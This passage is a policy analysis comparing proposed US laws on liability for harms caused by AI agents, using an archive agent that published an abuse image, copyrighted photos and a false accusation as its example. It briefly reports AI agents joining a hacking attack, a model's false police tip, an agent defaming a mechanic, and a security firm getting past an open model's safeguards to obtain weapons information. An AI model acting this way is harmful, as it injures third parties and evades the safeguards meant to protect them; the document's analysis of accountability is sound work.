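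The administration has also made demands without passing a law. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of its model's false police tip. Anthropic could disclose the tip only because it had reviewed what its models did. A threat against late disclosure puts no pressure on companies that never do such reviews, because they find nothing to disclose.

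### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced this bill on 1 October 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) mentions only plans to introduce it.

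The bill would amend the CFAA, the anti-hacking statute. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the standards for the two groups it covers:

- **Operators**, who correspond roughly to owners and deployers, would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

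Both groups would face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Roll Call describes the operator's standard more loosely, as reckless deployment, which could cover someone who didn't know the agent would break into anything.

The developer's standard would largely solve the problem of intent in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing they had such skills. A court would only have to decide whether the barriers around the test were reasonable. Because the standard includes what a developer "should have known", it would also remove most of the advantage of not testing a model, since a developer could not plead ignorance of a danger that a competent developer would have found.

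The phrase "should have known" is harder to justify in the criminal part of the bill, because it describes negligence, and prison for negligence is unusual. Almost any model that writes good software can also find flaws in it, so nearly every developer of a capable coding agent "should have known". Guilt would then depend on what a jury considers a reasonable safeguard. A large company can afford to document why it chose its safeguards, but a volunteer who publishes a free agent program may have no such records.

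Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China instead. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. This is a serious objection to rules that slow all development, but a weaker one to a duty to contain hacking tests properly, because containment costs little compared with training a model.

The bill is limited to hacking, so it would not cover the CSAM image, the copyrighted works or the accusation against the mechanic. Malware is the only kind of illegal content it might cover, because the CFAA also prohibits damaging computers by sending harmful code. Congress could adapt the civil part of the developer's standard to CSAM. A developer that knew its agents saved pictures from the open web, and had no reasonable means of checking them, would then have to compensate the child.

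### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and appears to have stayed there. The bill would create a federal product liability claim that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring for harm caused by AI systems.

Its definition of harm is far wider than the one in the EU's Product Liability Directive. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, harm includes "financial or reputational injury" and emotional distress, as well as physical injury and damage to property. A claimant could win by proving any of the following:

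- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took all possible care.

The design claim usually requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". "Design" includes the system's unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the agent to act as it did.

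The child would benefit most. Emotional distress would count as harm, so the child would no longer depend on state rules that restrict claims for it. The child could also cite the missing filter as the alternative design.

The photographers could argue that a lost licence fee is a financial injury. Because the bill creates a federal claim, copyright law would not override it as it does a state negligence claim, so the bill might let them sue despite *Cox*. A court might still refuse to read a general statute on AI products as undoing the Supreme Court's limits on copyright claims. The missing filter would not have stopped the copying, so the photographers would have to base their case on the missing approval step.

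The bill also covers the mechanic's reputational injury, but it leaves Section 230 unchanged, so the companies could claim immunity by arguing that someone else wrote the article. The First Amendment also restricts liability without fault for false statements, so the mechanic would probably be limited to the claims that require negligence.

#### Who pays under the bill

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. This probably includes both the subscription company that built the agent and the company that trained the model. The shop owner is a deployer, which the bill defines as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even privately. A deployer is liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer if a developer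 is in the case and able to pay.

The dismissal rule covers only claims under the bill, so the photographers could still sue the owner for infringement. Under a harsher exception, the deployer "may be held liable to the same extent" as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach. A shopkeeper who had done nothing wrong could then owe the child everything that a bankrupt AI company would have owed. The shopkeeper could seek repayment from that company but would probably recover little. The exception makes sense for a large business that might otherwise buy agents from an obscure supplier, because it encourages the business to choose one that can pay, but it makes much less sense for a small shop.

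The bill would also make terms in the contract between the two companies unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability. A developer that had capped its liability at a year's fees might then have to pay its full share.

#### The arguments over the bill

The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that strong product liability makes companies consider safety throughout development. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that AI companies should be accountable for AI products. The archive supports both points, because a filter is cheapest when the developer includes it from the start.

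Opponents expect the bill's costs to spread widely. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that it would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's definition of an AI system supports this concern. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the definition as broad. It covers software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to assist decisions, which could include a small company's stock-control program. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. That would help existing victims, but it cannot improve the design of products already sold, and their makers could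 not have included the risk in the price.

Judged by the three tests, the bill applies to the party that can install the filter and usually leaves someone to pay. It does less to reward companies for looking for illegal content. A developer can't escape the fourth kind of claim by staying ignorant, but a company gets no credit under the bill for monitoring its agents and reporting what it finds.

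A related Republican proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would also change Section 230. Depending on the final wording, the Section 230 change could affect the mechanic more than any new duty.

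### Liability without fault

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill. The CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue.

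The child, the photographers and the mechanic are all third parties, since none has a contract with the developer. The rule would help the child most if a good filter had missed a new image, because a claim under the CLAIM Act could then succeed where a negligence claim would fail. The benefit to the photographers and the mechanic depends on whether the final bill covers financial and reputational loss, and on how it fits with copyright law and Section 230.

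Supporters of strict liability can argue that when an agent causes harm despite its developer's best efforts, the developer should bear the cost rather than an unlucky stranger. The developer can pass that cost on to the people who benefit from agents. The best objection concerns harms that no developer can easily prevent, such as false accusations, where strict liability would encourage over-blocking. Strict liability therefore suits known abuse images much better than defamation.

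The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, favours making liability depend on the kind of system. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre argued for strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Each company responsible would be liable for the whole loss, so a victim could claim all of it from the richest one. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would have safe harbours. But a simple agent can publish an abuse image as easily as an advanced one, so a threshold based on capability fits catastrophic risks better than illegal content.

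### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced his AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack the same day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms, including shops and social networks, and switch between agents freely. Perplexity would have welcomed this right in its dispute with Amazon.

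In return, agent providers would owe duties to their users. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) lists a duty of loyalty and strict limits on the commercial use of people's data. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that under the June draft, a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before its agents could represent anyone. It would also have to keep real-time records of what each agent did and make them available to the user.

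These duties protect the owner from a disloyal agent but don't compensate strangers harmed by a loyal one. An agent that published the accusation to attract customers to the shop would have served its owner faithfully. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent's act binds its user. It might not cover the archive's agent at all, since it concerns large platforms and that agent worked mostly on the open web.

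The records could still be useful. A registered provider with a reliable log is much easier to trace than the operator of MJ Rathbun was, and a victim's lawyer could ask a court to order disclosure. An owner with permanent access to a full record would also find it a little harder to explain why they never looked, although an unread log does not prove that they knew about the content.

Registration would burden small providers more than large ones, and regulators could not enforce it against a person running free software at home under a false name. It would at least give them a list of the companies that run agents commercially.

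### Immunity in return for safeguards

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the options into three designs. The stick is tort liability, which the AI LEAD and CLAIM Acts would extend. The carrot is immunity for companies that adopt safeguards, and the net is a fund that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault.

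In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would shield developers from many civil claims if they met disclosure requirements, according to an adapted NBC story on NBC News Clone. It covers AI that doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and other professionals use in their work. It would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, and it appears to have made no progress since its introduction.

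The argument for the bill is that professionals are trained to check advice and are answerable for what they give. They also usually carry insurance, so an injured client would have someone to sue. If the developer publishes how it tested a model and where the model tends to fail, a lawyer can decide when to trust it. But this reasoning assumes that the professional sees the output before anyone acts on it, and an agent removes that step. The bill also rewards disclosure rather than safety, because a developer could openly state that its system had no filter and still keep the liability shield.

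The RISE Act would not apply to the bicycle archive, because the owner is not a professional advising a client. If a law firm's agent saved an abuse image while gathering evidence for a client, the firm's ability to check legal advice would not help prevent the download.

A better version would make immunity depend on safeguards that an independent auditor has tested. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, took this approach. It would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers a defence to some claims for injury or property damage.

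For an agent service, the auditor could run the closed-website test with harmless pictures and count how many the filter missed. The auditor could also check that staff read the alerts and that the company keeps its logs. A developer that now fears creating evidence against itself would have a reason to look for problems, because it would need the results to gain protection. Careful developers would also know in advance what the law required, instead of learning it from a jury years later.

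Auditors need a reason to be strict, because developers who choose and pay their own auditor may prefer the least demanding one. A certificate can also go out of date with the next software update. Audits are also expensive per task for developers whose agents perform few tasks. An audit costing $200,000 adds $20 a task for a developer whose agents perform 10,000 tasks a year, compared with 20 cents for one whose agents perform a million.

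Full immunity also fails the last test. If the certified filter misses a new abuse image, the child in it can't recover damages from the developer, and nobody else may be liable. The law could avoid this by protecting certified companies only from punitive damages and regulatory fines, while still requiring them to compensate victims.

### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims without a finding that any particular company was to blame. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants must link the injury to the vaccine, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer made a mistake. They generally have to apply to the fund before suing.

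The main advantage of using the fund for agents is that it would still have money when the responsible developer had gone bankrupt or the owner had disappeared. It could also cover harm from free software if commercial developers paid the levy. Those developers would object to paying for other people's agents, although some of them publish the models those agents run on.

A fund financed by a flat levy gives developers too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose ten developers without filters pay into the fund, and each one's agents perform a million tasks and cause $2 million of harm a year. The levy would have to be $2 a task. If one developer spent 40 cents a task on a filter, it would prevent $1.6 million of harm a year, but the levy would fall by only 16 cents because the saving would be spread over all ten million tasks. The developer would therefore not buy the filter. If the levy reflected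 each developer's own record, that developer's levy would fall by $1.60 a task, which is much more than the filter costs. The fund would then need to know which developer's agent had caused each harm, so it would depend on logs as much as a court does.

American victims of CSAM already have a small fund of this kind. Under a 2018 law named partly after Amy, the woman in the *Paroline* case, a victim can choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation and funded by charges on convicted offenders. The payment requires a conviction for a CSAM offence involving the victim's image. Nobody in the archive case had guilty knowledge, so the child could not qualify through a conviction from that case. Congress could remove the conviction requirement for images that agents distribute, and pay for the change with a levy on agent services.

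A fund suits the other claims less well. The photographers' losses are small and easy to price, so a licensing scheme would compensate them just as well. The mechanic needs a correction at least as much as money, and a fund cannot provide one if it never decides whether the accusation is false.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

All the liability proposals let companies decide how to avoid paying. A proposal called law-following AI would instead require the agent itself to refuse illegal acts, even when its owner asks for them. But an agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* recommends making agents "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights, so that an agent could literally violate a statute. A simpler alternative is to prohibit acts that would be illegal if a human did them,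 which is close to how some state laws on advanced AI already describe dangerous behaviour.

Giving agents actual legal duties could also affect vicarious liability, which currently fails because there is no first wrongdoer. If an agent breached its duty, a court could attribute that wrong to the owner or the company. Legislators would need to say whether they wanted that result. Otherwise, a rule meant to govern how agents are designed could make the shop owner liable for an agent they could not have controlled.

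The duty would work differently for each kind of material. The agent wrote captions for the archive's pictures, so its model processed the CSAM image and could have detected what it probably showed and stopped. Copyright is harder, because infringement does not depend on knowledge and web pages often don't say who owns a picture. An agent that followed the rule literally would publish nothing without proof of a licence, and would leave out many old photographs that anyone may use. In the mechanic's case, the agent would have even less information. The accusation would be lawful if it were true, and the agent could not tell from the article whether it was.

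Supporters can point out that refusal is the only one of these designs meant to prevent the harm, even when the owner wants to commit the crime. Human employees are also supposed to refuse criminal instructions. Critics can ask whose law the agent should follow, since a web archive is available everywhere and some governments prohibit reporting that others protect. Legislators could begin with acts that are criminal in almost every country, such as distributing CSAM, and leave contested questions to people.

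An agent's duty to refuse would not compensate anyone, because the agent owns nothing. The law would also have to penalize developers who sell agents that don't comply, and provide compensation when an agent fails to refuse. Regular testing would be the natural way to show compliance, so the duty could reward developers for checking their agents, provided the law allowed testing for CSAM.

### Small developers and open-weight models

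Strict rules cause the most difficulty for models with public weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban such models, 葉 reports. The companies argued that open models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Small developers depend on open models because they cannot afford to train a large model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open models help defenders on balance. The British security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

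None of the main bills would ban open models, but liability could discourage companies from releasing them. The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor "reasonably anticipated" it. Developers know that people remove the safeguards from open models, so the exception might not cover the most common case. If the developer were abroad and beyond the reach of the courts, the person using the model could be held liable in its place. The bill requires foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive court papers, but that does not guarantee that the developers will pay.

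For illegal content, legislators could avoid much of this by placing the duty on whoever offers a finished agent to the public. That company controls the browser, the storage and the upload tool, and can add a filter whichever model it uses. The developer of the weights would remain liable for faults in the model. The rule still could not be enforced in practice against a person who assembled an agent at home from free parts, and only a compensation fund would be able to pay that person's victims.

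### The proposals compared

The table uses the archive as an example to show what each proposal would cover. "Preventer" means the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, usually the company that built or ran the agent. No bill in the table appears to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Liability and main defence | CSAM image | Forty works | Accusation | Reaches the preventer? | Rewards looking? | Leaves someone able to pay? |
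|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law (White House position) | Varies by claim; often lack of knowledge or fault | Uncertain | Mainly against the owner | Doubtful | Sometimes | Often not | Sometimes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (announced October 2026) | Developers without reasonable safeguards; reckless operators | No | No | No | Yes, for hacking | Partly | Usually, for hacking |
| AI LEAD Act (introduced September 2025) | Developers for carelessness or defects; deployers in limited cases | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, if Section 230 allows | Yes | Partly | Usually, but it may be the owner |
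| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | Developers; reasonable care is no defence | Probably | Depends on harms covered | Depends on harms covered | Yes | Partly | If the developer is solvent |
| Aguirre's proposal (essay, 2025) | Developers of highly capable autonomous systems, without fault | Only above the threshold | Only above the threshold | Only above the threshold | Often | Partly | Usually |
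| AI AGENT Act (introduced July 2026) | Agent providers, for duties owed to users | No | No | No | No | Yes, through records | No |
| RISE Act (introduced June 2025) | Shields developers that disclose; professionals remain liable | No | No | No | No | Partly | Often, through professional insurance |
| Immunity for audited safeguards | Certification is the developer's defence | Protects the developer | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Through the audit | Yes | No, if immunity is full |
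| Compensation fund | Industry levy; no fault needed | Yes, if included | Poor fit | Poor fit | Only if the levy varies | Only if the levy varies | Yes |
| Law-following AI | Developers whose agents do not refuse illegal acts | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if testing is lawful | Not by itself |
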